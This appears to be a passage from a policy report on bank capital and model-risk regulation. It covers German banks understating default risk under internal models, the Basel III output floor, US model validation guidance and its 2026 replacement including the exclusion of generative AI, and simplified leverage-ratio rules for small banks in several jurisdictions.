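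Part of the evidence on incentives comes from sorting the loans into four equal groups by their estimated probability of default. In the lowest group, where reducing an estimate saves the most capital, banks reported an average probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. In the highest group, the actual default rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. Honest mistakes would produce some of this difference, because sorting by estimate puts the accidentally low ones together. But if honest mistakes had cancelled out overall, the highest estimates would have been too high, and they were still too low.

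Another test avoids that problem by comparing different banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default, as did banks that relied more on lending for income.

Behn and colleagues calculate that if banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. About 70% of the shortfall came from the loans with the lowest estimated default rates.

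### Whether the banks knew

Banks underestimated defaults mainly on new loans. By 2009, they had underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. They did not significantly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new approach. A supervisor would probably have noticed if they had. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. One possible reason for the larger errors on new loans is that loan officers left out unfavourable information that only they had, such as doubts about a company's managers.

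A more innocent explanation is the winner's curse. Suppose five banks assess the same company and one model is too optimistic by accident. That bank needs the least capital for the loan, so it can offer the best terms and win the customer. Only its risk estimate then goes into the register, not the more accurate ones from the other four banks. Risk estimates for new loans would therefore be too low even if nobody had tried to lower them.

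Interest rates suggest that the banks had some idea of the risk. They charged an average of 8.8% on loans whose risk estimates determined capital requirements and 7.9% on the others, and the difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company. But the register does not record interest rates, so the researchers had to infer them from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for fewer than 12,000 of nearly 300,000 observations. The evidence that banks understated risk is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they did so knowingly. Either way, the banks held less capital than the regulation intended.

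Supervisors could easily have missed the problem because they checked models one at a time. In a portfolio of 200 loans, a stated default probability of 0.06% implies about 0.1 defaults a year, while the true rate of 0.53% implies about one. But even if the stated probability were correct and defaults were independent, at least one loan would default in about one year in nine. Behn and colleagues had five years of data from 45 banks, as well as the interest rates, which supervisors did not see.

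Having supervisors write the models might not solve the problem. Behn and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular result. Banks would learn which borrowers' risk a supervisor's model underestimated and lend more to them.

### How large banks gained

After the reform, lending by the 45 banks grew by about 9% relative to lending by banks that kept the fixed weights. This comparison is not conclusive on its own, because the financial crisis began soon afterwards and may have affected large and small banks differently. But when a company borrowed from both groups, the 45 banks also increased their lending to it more than the other banks did. Within the 45 banks, loans that had moved to the new approach grew by about 8% more than loans that had not.

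The Basel Committee intended part of the advantage. It set the formula so that internal models would require slightly less capital on average, to compensate banks for the cost of adopting them. When Behn and colleagues applied the formula to loans still under the fixed weights, the average risk weight fell only from 61.6% to 59%. Loans already under internal models averaged 49%. Some of that further difference reflects different borrowers and collateral, but the gap was still about 6.5 percentage points for the same company in the same year.

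Among the 45 banks, the larger ones understated default probabilities less than the smaller ones did. The competitive advantage therefore came mainly from being able to use a model at all. A savings bank that judged its borrowers perfectly still had to hold $8 against each $100 loan, because it could not afford the system it needed to set capital by its own estimates. Behn and colleagues call the result a subsidy to size. They do not conclude that the reform did more harm than good, since some companies benefited from the extra credit.

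A firm has a reason to be lenient when its own test determines its obligations, and if the test is expensive, only large firms can benefit from that leniency. A frontier developer has a similar incentive when it tests a model against a threshold in its own policy, because a result below the threshold spares it the cost of further safeguards. In Germany, outsiders could detect this leniency because banks also made risk estimates that did not affect their capital requirements, and because enough borrowers defaulted to check both sets of estimates.

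### The output floor

Basel III kept internal models but restricted them. Banks can no longer use the advanced version for companies with annual revenue above €500 million, and the Committee set stricter minimums for some of the estimates. It also added the output floor, which limits how much models can reduce a bank's total risk-weighted assets:

risk-weighted assets = the higher of the bank's own total and 72.5% of the total under the fixed weights

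In an example that Arnal and Lannoo take from the Committee, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets as 76, while the fixed weights give 140. The floor raises the bank's figure to 101.5 (72.5% of 140), so with a capital requirement of 8% it needs capital of 8.12 instead of 6.08. A bank with the same assets but no models would need 11.2.

The floor is a crude check because it does not depend on whether a bank's estimates are right. Suppose all of a bank's loans are like the $100 loan above, with a true default probability of 1%. If the bank reports 0.5%, the floor raises its capital per loan from $5.57 to $5.80, which is still $1.59 less than an accurate estimate would require. A bank that correctly reports 0.1% for all its borrowers must raise its capital per loan from $2.37 to $5.80. The floor therefore penalises an accurate bank with very safe borrowers more than a bank that moderately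 understates its risk. It does narrow large banks' advantage over small banks, which need $8 in either case.

The European Union is phasing in the floor, from 50% in 2025 to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, the floor in the Committee's example is 77, barely above the bank's own figure of 76, so it has had little effect on such a bank so far. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) reports that the full floor would raise EU banks' risk-weighted assets by an average of 8% by 2033.

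A temporary EU exception also weakens the floor. Until the end of 2032, banks may count loans to some unrated companies at 65% instead of 100% when they calculate the floor, if they estimate the default probability at no more than 0.5%. A bank's own estimates can therefore lower the floor that is supposed to check them. For a bank with only such loans, the full floor would be 47% (0.725 × 65%), well below the 69.61% that the formula gives at a probability of 0.5%.

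Most other members of the Basel Committee have adopted the floor, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). KPMG's *Basel 3.1* reports that Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will phase in the floor between 2027 and 2030. In March 2026, American regulators instead proposed to stop the largest banks from using internal models for most credit and operational risk, which would make a floor largely unnecessary.

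In 2026, the European Commission asked whether it should lower the output floor or make the temporary exceptions permanent. It plans a banking reform by early 2027 (Euronews, *EU plans banking reform by early 2027 to unlock billions in investment*, 2026). The French supervisor wants permanent changes, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands have resisted (Wilkes, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*, 2026).

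On 1 December, a deputy head of the French supervisor argued that reviews and repairs of banks' models had already dealt with unjustified differences in risk weights (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). The European Central Bank's review from 2016 to 2021 produced more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it covered. But Arnal and Lannoo conclude from the same review that checking models one by one is not enough, because large differences remained after five years of close supervision. They also find no evidence that capital requirements have limited euro-area banks' capacity to lend.

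European banking associations want to build the temporary exceptions into the fixed weights, which could extend those exceptions to small banks. But a bank without an approved model would need some other way to show that a company's probability of default is below 0.5%.

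## Model validation guidance: from large United States banks to small ones and abroad

German supervisors checked a bank's models because the bank wanted to use them to set its capital requirement. American regulators went further and asked banks to check almost every model they used, whether or not it affected capital. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued this guidance jointly in April 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The OCC issued it as Bulletin 2011-12. The guidance was not legally binding, but it came to work much like a rule, even at small banks, until the agencies replaced it in April 2026.

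### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The guidance defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This includes credit scores, forecasts of losses in a recession and formulas for pricing bonds. A model can cause harm if it is wrong, or if it is sound but people use it for the wrong purpose.

The OCC had already issued guidance on model validation in 2000, and the capital rules required banks to validate their internal models. The 2011 guidance asked banks to validate models across their whole business and set out how they should build, document and oversee them.

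The model validation guidance took "effective challenge" as its guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. This depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. For example, reviewers have the wrong incentive if their bonuses depend on launching the model, and they have no influence if nobody reads their reports.

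Suppose a bank builds a model to score applicants for car loans. The model uses each applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate the probability of default within a year, and the bank turns down anyone above 5%. The bank first adds the model to its inventory, a list of every model in use, in development or recently retired.

Someone who did not build the model and has no stake in the result then examines its conceptual soundness, which means whether the design, data and assumptions make sense. This reviewer might notice that the data cover only applicants the bank accepted, so they don't show how rejected applicants would have repaid, or that the data come from years of low unemployment, when few borrowers defaulted. The guidance warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times.

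Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it. Staff check that the software handles the data correctly and that new applicants still resemble the people in the original data. They might compare the scores with a credit bureau's, or count how often loan officers overrule the model. If the bank starts using it for small-business loans, staff also have to check that it works for those.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. Suppose the model gave 1,000 borrowers an average 2% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank should see about 20 defaults, but it sees 31. If the model were right and borrowers defaulted independently, 31 or more defaults would occur only about 1% of the time. Unless a recession explains the difference, the model is probably too optimistic, and the bank should adjust or rebuild it.

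A small bank can follow the same steps but learn much less from them. With 100 borrowers, it would expect two defaults a year. Three defaults would be almost the same rate as at the larger bank, but even if the model were accurate, the small bank would see three or more in about one year in three. Under the guidance, senior managers at a bank short of data should know the model's limitations, and the bank might restrict the model's use or rely partly on other methods. Banks that depended less on models could take a simpler approach, but the guidance did not exempt banks below any particular size.

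### How it reached small banks

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the guidance in June 2017 so that banks would face consistent expectations whichever agency supervised them. In *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017), the FDIC said it did not expect the guidance to apply to banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky. It explained that small banks typically did not use models in these ways.

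The $1 billion figure applied only to banks that the FDIC supervised. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) gives it as the size at which the earlier guidance became most relevant, but the 2011 letter does not mention it. A national bank with $500 million in assets had only the general promise that supervisors would take its size into account.

Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz (2017) write in *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?* that the FDIC had been applying the guidance in examinations of its larger and more complex banks for some time before formally adopting it. They took the adoption as a sign that a broader set of banks would soon face closer scrutiny.

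The guidance also reached systems that are not much like credit scores. Banks must report suspected money laundering, and many use software to flag unusual transactions. Some of this software is statistical, but some just applies fixed rules, such as flagging repeated cash deposits above a set amount. In 2021 the agencies issued a statement on how the guidance related to these systems. Banking Exchange's *Regulators Reviewing Money-Laundering, Artificial Intelligence Rules* reported that they also asked banks how they were using the guidance in this work.

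Orrick notes that the 2021 statement covered how to categorise such systems, avoid duplicate testing and leave room for rapid updates. Rapid updates matter because criminals change their methods, and a bank that has to complete a full validation before every change will react slowly. The statement offered banks some relief, which they would hardly have needed unless they were already applying the guidance to these systems.

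Financial technology companies, insurers and asset managers also borrowed the guidance for their own policies because few other documents were as concrete. Companies that supplied banks had a commercial reason to follow it, since a bank that has to validate a product asks the vendor for evidence.

### How guidance hardened into a rule

The 2011 letter went to the head of supervision at each regional Federal Reserve Bank and was meant for supervisors as well as banks. An examiner who finds a weakness can formally criticise the bank, which then has to show how it has addressed the problem. For a small bank, producing another report may be easier than arguing that it can do less under the guidance because of its size.

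Annual validation is the clearest example. The letter asked banks to check at least once a year whether each model was working and whether its existing validation was sufficient, which is less than validating every model again from scratch. But by 2025 the OCC found it necessary to tell community banks (small local banks) that its guidance did not require them to validate models annually. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) quotes this clarification.

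A yearly deadline is also easy to enforce. An examiner can see whether a report is more than twelve months old, but needs to know both the model and the bank to judge whether a lighter check would have been enough. This may be why the most specific parts of the flexible guidance were the most strictly applied in practice.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that supervisors had over time applied the guidance beyond its original purpose and in unintended ways. Orrick reports that the guidance led to heavy spending on regular validation, documentation and separate reporting lines, and that industry feedback and the OCC's comments suggested it was applied too prescriptively, especially at community banks.

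Bowman was defending a change her own agency had just made, and banks have an obvious interest in lighter supervision. Neither account shows how many small banks the examiners pressed. The OCC's clarification is better evidence, because an agency has little reason to deny a requirement unless someone thinks it exists.

### Britain and Canada

Other countries issued their own guidance. *What Is SR 11-7?*, a page by the modelling software maker MathWorks, lists an older British statement, SS3/18, among local guidance similar to the American text. SS3/18 covered the models banks use in stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession.

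Its successor, SS1/23, which Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published in 2023, covers all types of model. It applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to set their capital requirements with internal models. A building society that uses the fixed risk weights is exempt, however many other models it has. So are most small lenders, though permission to use a capital model is a poor indicator of how much a lender relies on models elsewhere.

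Canada's Guideline E-23 covers far more firms. The federal financial supervisor published a version in September 2025 that takes effect in May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. It includes AI-based models and applies proportionately, so a small trust company is covered but can do less than a large bank. The American guidance of 2011 took the same approach, and its history suggests that much will depend on whether Canadian examiners accept smaller firms' simpler practices.

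### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three American agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, according to size and use of models; the FDIC generally left out those under $1 billion | Mainly those above $30 billion |
| Models | Any method that uses theory to turn data into quantitative estimates | Complex methods only; no simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
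| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Reviewers | Generally staff who neither build nor use the model | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The text keeps the three parts of validation and effective challenge, but lets banks decide how much of each they need. Banks should weigh a model's inherent risk, such as its complexity and the quality of its data, and its importance to the business. If the car-loan model covers 1% of a bank's lending, the bank might only list it and monitor its performance. If it covers half, the bank should test it much more thoroughly.

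The guidance may still be relevant to a bank with $30 billion or less in assets if the bank uses many complex models or does business unusual for a community bank. The agencies describe this threshold differently. The OCC's notice describes the guidance as applicable to all community banks, subject to its stated limits. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes it as generally not applying to banks at or below the threshold unless they have significant exposure to model risk.

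A bank on either side of the line will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring the guidance. The FDIC's summary adds that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. All three agencies can still act against a bank whose poor handling of models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner can therefore still object when a bank loses money on a scoring model that nobody checked, but not merely because the bank has no annual report.

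Some practices from the old guidance may outlast it. Three days after the agencies revised the guidance, Independent Banker's *Agencies issue revised model risk management guidance* (2026) still referred community banks to their trade association's model risk webinar and model risk policy template.

### Models a bank cannot inspect

Small banks often buy models from vendors, who may treat the code and data as trade secrets. The 2011 letter still asked banks to validate every part of a purchased model, as they would a model they had built. The longer guidance attached to the letter advised banks that could not see the code to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

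For a purchased car-loan model, sensitivity analysis could mean submitting made-up applications and changing one detail at a time. If raising only the income makes an applicant look riskier, the bank should ask the vendor why. Benchmarking could mean scoring the same applicants with a second product. The bank can also compare the vendor's estimates with its own borrowers' repayments, which doesn't require access to the code.

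The 2026 text keeps most of this. It acknowledges that banks may not receive the code, data or methodology, but still calls it important to validate vendor products and allows an outside party to do so. Sound practice includes understanding a product's design and development data, monitoring its performance and justifying any changes that customise it for the bank. The guidance does not oblige vendors to disclose anything, so a vendor that refuses to describe its data can still make part of this impossible.

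Small banks also have little data for comparing estimates with outcomes. A bank with 100 loans cannot tell a default rate of 2% from one of 3%, but a validator who combined the records of ten similar banks could. The vendor, or an outside firm working for several banks, is better placed to do this than any single bank. Each bank would still have to check whether its own borrowers resembled the other banks' borrowers.

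The agencies' guidance on managing suppliers may come to matter more to small banks here. Bowman criticised it as vague in its scope and application. In September 2026 the agencies proposed a replacement and issued a statement on community banks' dealings with core service providers, the companies that run their main computer systems (Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026)). They extended the comment period in November.

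### Whether the agencies retreated too far

The best argument for the change is that the old guidance could make a small bank spend money without learning much about its models. If the bank has too few loans to test a model's accuracy, its annual validation report will consist largely of design descriptions and vendor reassurances. Bowman adds that small banks have fewer resources than large ones but still need to offer their customers new technology. A bank that follows its largest rivals' procedures for every modest tool may decide not to buy the tool.

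A bank's size is a poor measure of the harm a faulty model can do, however. If 200 community banks buy the same scoring product and it underestimates defaults, all of them will make bad loans at once. Under the new text, banks should consider how errors might combine across models, but only across the models within one bank. None of the 200 banks would see the wider problem, and each could reasonably regard its own exposure as small. Examiners who visit many banks could spot the pattern if they still ask about the product.

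The new text is also less strict about who does the checking. It still calls for "sufficient independence", but Orrick notes that it drops the earlier detail on separate reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers. Dropping the annual cycle seems easier to defend than relaxing independence. German banks underestimated defaults despite yearly validation, so a regular cycle does not guarantee accurate estimates. Those banks also had an incentive to underestimate, which is a reason to care about what the reviewer stands to gain.

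In Congress, criticism has focused on supervisors' powers more generally. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator warned that they could obstruct the oversight needed as AI increases cyber risks.

### Generative AI and the examiners' questions

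The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Ordinary machine-learning models remain covered. For the excluded systems, the guidance refers banks to their general risk management and governance.

The exclusion partly corrects a poor fit between the guidance and generative AI. Under both the old definition and the new one, a model produces quantitative estimates. A chatbot that drafts letters to customers does not, so it has no predicted default rate to compare with the real one. Vendors may also update such a system several times between annual reviews. But the exclusion also covers generative systems that do produce estimates. One that estimated the probability of default on a car loan would do the same job as the bank's scoring model and could be wrong in the same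 way, yet only the scoring model would come under the guidance.

Critics in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complain that banks now have to work out the controls alone, particularly for agentic AI. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners have tools they can use even without new rules. The two positions are compatible, since examiners may have ample power to object to a system even if the bank has little idea beforehand of what would satisfy them.

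In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. A 2021 request asked how banks governed and controlled AI and what difficulties they had developing and managing it (CFPB's *Request for information and comment on financial institutions' use of artificial intelligence*).

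Meanwhile, supervisors have been questioning banks directly about AI. By June, examiners were raising it in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three leading American regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

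On 4 November the OCC then issued a written framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the term that a recent executive order applies to AI. Its sixteen components include testing, vendor risk and human oversight. The OCC advises judging a system more by its authority and what could happen if it failed than by its sophistication. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

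The OCC took care not to create another SR 11-7. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks, that banks need not assess themselves against it, and that examiners should tailor their work to a community bank's size and complexity. But the framework restores some of what the April guidance left out. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that principles from model risk management may be useful for AI, with the frequency and independence of checks adapted to the system. The law firm also tells its clients that the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider.

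A bank that reads the framework for that purpose will probably prepare the documents it mentions, even though no one has asked for them. The 2011 guidance also allowed for differences in bank size, but examiners still applied it too rigidly. This time the OCC has said from the start that it is not creating new expectations, and a small bank can cite that statement if an examiner asks for too much.

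The OCC supervises only some banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of banks, usually alongside a federal agency, and in September their umbrella group published its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Many small banks are therefore likely to face these questions in an examination before any federal rule on generative AI exists.

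## Simplified capital rules for small banks

Under flexible guidance, a small bank may have to argue with its examiner about whether it has done enough. For capital, American regulators give small banks the option of meeting a fixed number instead. Since 2020, a bank with less than $10 billion in assets and a fairly simple business has been able to skip the risk-weighted calculations if its capital is high enough relative to its total assets. By mid-2025, fewer than half of qualifying banks had chosen this option.

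### The community bank leverage ratio

Mayer Brown's *Leverage Ratio Reform for Community Banks Proposed by Federal Regulators* (2026) notes that American capital rules fill more than 250 pages, and that a significant part of them applies to practically all of the country's 4,000 or more banks. In 2018 Congress told regulators to create a simpler option for community banks, with a minimum between 8% and 10%. They chose 9%, then lowered it to 8% from 1 July 2026. The calculation is:

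community bank leverage ratio = tier 1 capital ÷ average total assets

Tier 1 capital consists mainly of shareholders' money and retained profits. A bank with $42 million in Tier 1 capital and $500 million in assets has a ratio of 8.4%. It did not qualify under the 9% requirement, which called for more than $45 million. It has qualified since the requirement fell to 8% in July, and now has $2 million more than it needs.

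Under the final rule, OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), an eligible bank must also have:

- less than $10 billion in total assets
- off-balance-sheet exposures of no more than 25% of total assets
- trading assets and liabilities of no more than 5% of total assets

The two percentage limits cover risks that the ratio measures badly. Off-balance-sheet exposures include guarantees and promises to lend, which can lead to losses but do not count as assets until the bank pays out. Without a limit, a bank could make large promises with no effect on its ratio. The $500 million bank can have up to $125 million of these exposures, not counting promises it can cancel at any time. Trading assets count towards the ratio, but they can lose value much faster than ordinary loans.

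An American bank ordinarily has to meet four ratios to be "well capitalized", the top regulatory category. It needs a leverage ratio of at least 5%, and its common equity, tier 1 capital and total capital must be at least 6.5%, 8% and 10% of risk-weighted assets. A bank that opts in to the simplified rule counts as meeting all four if a single ratio is above 8%, and it no longer has to calculate or report its risk-weighted ratios.

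### A stricter minimum in exchange

Suppose the $500 million bank's assets have an average risk weight of 70%, so it has $350 million of risk-weighted assets. Under the ordinary rules it would need $28 million of tier 1 capital to be well capitalized. Its total capital would have to reach $35 million, but part of that could take weaker forms, such as long-term debt. Under the simplified rule it would need more than $40 million, all of it tier 1.

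A capital ratio that isn't adjusted for risk has to be higher than a risk-weighted one to give the same protection. The Federal Reserve (2025) illustrates this with two hypothetical assets. In a severe shock, the risky asset loses 10% of its value and the safe one loses 2%. Regulators who cannot tell the two apart have to require 10% capital from every bank, because any bank might hold only the risky asset. With risk weights of 100% and 20%, they could require 2% from a bank that held only the safe asset and 6% from a bank that held equal amounts of both. The simpler rule therefore raises capital requirements most for the banks with the safest assets.

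The American rule follows this pattern. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC looked at 1,768 banking organisations that qualified for the simplified rule but had not opted in. For all but five, 8% of total assets was a stricter requirement than 8% of risk-weighted assets. The simplified rule is more lenient only when a bank's risk-weighted assets exceed its total assets.

The Basel Committee recommends the same exchange in its guidance on proportionality, which advises authorities to make their approaches conservative and simple to implement. *Simple, resilient and proportional*, a study for the Financial Stability Institute (Beissinger, Coelho and Zamil, 2026), shortens this aim to "conservative yet simple". A simple rule will misjudge some banks, so the minimum should be high enough that most of the mistakes require too much capital rather than too little.

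### Why eligible banks decline a simpler rule

In mid-2025, 84% of community banking organisations qualified for the simplified rule, and 48% of those had opted in. That is about 40% of all community banks, up from 35% when the rule began (Perry, 2025, *Community Bank Leverage Ratio (CBLR) election has remained stable*). Among eligible banks, 53% of those with less than $1 billion in assets had opted in, compared with 28% of those above $1 billion. The difference makes sense if the risk-weighted calculations cost about the same at any bank, because the saving then matters more to a small one.

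Even so, the saving may be modest. In January 2020 the regulators estimated that preparing the quarterly report would take banks about 3.5 hours less on average, mostly because of the new rule. They assumed that 60% of banks would adopt it, so the saving would be about six hours for each bank that did. The estimate leaves out other costs, such as record-keeping systems and outside vendors, because the regulators lacked the information to quantify the whole saving.

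In return, a bank accepts a smaller margin above its capital requirement. With $42 million of tier 1 capital, the $500 million bank would be at least $7 million above every requirement under the ordinary rules, but a $2 million loss would be enough to breach the simplified rule.

Some eligible banks told regulators that the rule did not give them effective relief. The 2025 proposal *Regulatory Capital Rule* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC) records complaints that the ratio was too high and that a bank falling below it had only two quarters to recover before it had to return to the risk-weighted rules. Some banks that opted in keep a second set of records in case this happens, so they still do much of the work the rule was supposed to spare them. A small AI deployer allowed a shorter evaluation might likewise keep preparing for the full one if a single product update could make it mandatory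 again at short notice.

During the consultation, one commenter asked the regulators to forbid examiners from requiring the old ratios from banks in the simplified regime. The regulators replied that these banks do not have to calculate the old ratios, and that it had never been their policy to ask for a plan for returning to them.

The eligibility tests take work too. A Mayer Brown partner told American Banker in *Regulators reduce leverage ratio for community banks* that small banks find the limits on trading and off-balance-sheet business burdensome to calculate. The firm notes that the law does not require these tests, but dropping the off-balance-sheet limit would let banks take on risks that the ratio does not count. Before the rule took effect, CSBS, the umbrella group for state supervisors, similarly warned in *Regulatory Capital Rule* that extra tests for certain mortgage and tax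 assets would just shift the burden from calculating capital to calculating eligibility. The final rule left those tests out.

Banks with more capital are more likely to opt in, as the figures for mid-2025 show:

| Leverage ratio | Share of eligible banks that had opted in |
|---|---|
| 9–10% | 31% |
| 10–11% | 43% |
| 11–12% | 48% |
| Above 12% | 57% |

This fits the complaint that the minimum was uncomfortably high. But 43% of the banks in the top group also stayed out, although they were at least three percentage points above the minimum and had little reason to worry about falling below it. Some may have been planning a merger, or may already have had software that made the ordinary calculations easy. The roughly 30 comments on the proposal do not establish why banks stayed out. Nobody opposed the lower ratio, but the banks and trade associations that commented stood to gain from it.

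Experience also suggests that a lower minimum will not attract many more banks. When Congress temporarily cut the ratio to 8% in 2020, only 141 more institutions joined between the first and second quarters, though the pandemic makes that a poor test. The regulators estimate that the permanent cut will bring in another 323, for a total of 2,039, which would still be only about half of eligible institutions.

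Risk Quantum's analysis of balance sheets for 30 June, *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks* (2026), found that the changes cut the number of community banks ineligible for the simplified rule from 408 to 60. Whether eligible banks choose it also depends on what the ordinary rules require. In March 2026 the regulators proposed changes to the risk-weighted rules, and they acknowledge that lower risk-weighted requirements could lead fewer banks to choose the simplified rule.

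### When a bank stops qualifying

Suppose the $500 million bank writes off $4 million of bad loans early in 2027. Its capital falls to $38 million, and its ratio is about 7.7% at the end of March. Small banks often cannot raise money from investors quickly, so the bank has to rebuild its capital from profits. If it retains $625,000 a quarter, it will be back above 8% at the end of December.

The old grace period lasted two quarters, and banks with a ratio of 8% or less could not use it. The new one lasts four quarters, so the bank can stay in the simplified regime all year. The bank has to meet every test again by the end of March 2028 or start reporting risk-weighted ratios.

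The regulators also limited the grace period. A bank can use it only while its ratio stays above 7%, and not if it has already used it in eight of the previous 20 quarters. A bank that stops qualifying because of a merger gets no grace period. The 7% floor forces a bank to return to the more complicated calculation just when it is losing money, which is a bad time for its staff but also when its supervisor most needs to know how risky its assets are.

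Between the second quarter of 2022 and the end of 2024, 210 institutions entered the grace period. Perry reports that a low leverage ratio is the cause about 80% of the time. Of the 210, 119 recovered within two quarters each time they entered it and stayed in the regime. Another 28 had to leave at least once but qualified again within four quarters, so a four-quarter grace period would have helped about one in eight. It may do more for banks that never joined because they feared having to leave.

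A longer grace period could also tempt a weakening bank to put off raising capital. One commenter suggested requiring banks to present a recovery plan to their boards in the first quarter. The regulators declined, partly because a bank may prefer to use the time to prepare for the ordinary rules, and partly because it may have stopped qualifying for another reason, such as growth.

### How five other jurisdictions simplify

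Beissinger and colleagues compare the American rule with the regimes in five other jurisdictions. Some of the table's details on the European regimes come from *Simplification of regulations for small banks in Europe and the United States* (2026), a report by KZBS, an association of Polish cooperative banks.

| Jurisdiction | Who qualifies | What is simpler | What is stricter or stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
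| United States | Banks under $10 billion with limited trading and off-balance-sheet business | No risk-weighted ratios | Leverage ratio above 8%, instead of 5% |
| Switzerland | Banks in the two lowest-risk supervisory categories, on application | No risk-weighted ratios or net stable funding ratio; fewer detailed rules on outsourcing and risk control | Leverage ratio of at least 8%; liquidity coverage ratio of at least 110% |
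| United Kingdom (from January 2027) | Banks up to £20 billion with mostly domestic lending, little trading and no internal models for credit risk | One capital buffer instead of several; simpler rules for trading risk | Risk-weighted ratios stay |
| European Union | Non-complex banks up to €5 billion | Shorter reports and public disclosures | Much the same capital, leverage and liquidity requirements as other banks |
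| China | Small banks, defined partly by assets | No capital buffers; no capital charge for trading losses | Higher minimum for common equity than Basel's |
| Brazil | Small banks, defined partly by assets | Limited changes to risk-weighted rules; lighter public disclosure | Reports to supervisors largely unchanged |

Switzerland's regime most resembles the American one, but a bank has to apply and show that it meets the criteria. The supervisor, FINMA, can refuse a bank that is under investigation over money laundering, for example, or one that takes too much interest-rate risk. In 2024, 55 banks and securities firms took part, about a quarter of those in the two eligible categories, though some of the others would not have met the criteria. Lenz & Staehelin's *Switzerland Banking Regulation* (2026) notes that the regime also reduces how often banks need audits.

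Lighter capital rules have not ended small Swiss banks' complaints about supervision. At a symposium in September, FINMA's Stefan Walter told them he kept hearing that the authority was strict with small banks and left large ones largely alone (Walter 2026, *FINMA's supervision of small banks*). He said he took the criticism seriously because an inspection involves a lot of effort.

Britain simplified the risk-weighted rules instead of replacing them. A low-risk bank can therefore still hold less capital than a risky one of the same size, but it has to keep calculating risk weights. Britain also uses averages to test whether a bank qualifies, while the United States gives banks a grace period. Britain averages a bank's assets over three years, and the British share of the bank's lending has to average at least 85% over the same period and never fall below 75%. Averaging makes one unusual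 quarter less likely to disqualify a bank from the simplified rules.

The European Union has reduced small banks' paperwork much more than their capital calculations. Germany's financial supervisor and central bank have proposed going further by replacing the risk-weighted requirements with a leverage ratio. According to banking.vision, a bank would have to apply to join the scheme and regularly confirm that it still qualified. *Bold step by German supervisors on small bank regulation*, an editorial in Börsen-Zeitung, urged careful thought about how far the EU should depart from the Basel framework. KZBS, whose members would benefit from lighter rules, argues that the extra work the current rules require of small banks does not make them safer.

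Beissinger and colleagues advise authorities to match each exemption to an entry test. For example, a regime that exempts small banks from the capital charge for trading losses should admit only banks that trade little. Britain applies a similar test to funding. A bank there can ignore the net stable funding ratio if its retail deposit ratio, a simpler measure of how much it relies on ordinary savers, has averaged at least 50% over the past year.

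Two of the six jurisdictions exempt small banks from all numerical liquidity requirements, even though extra capital does not keep a bank from running out of cash.

### Whether simpler rules make banks weaker

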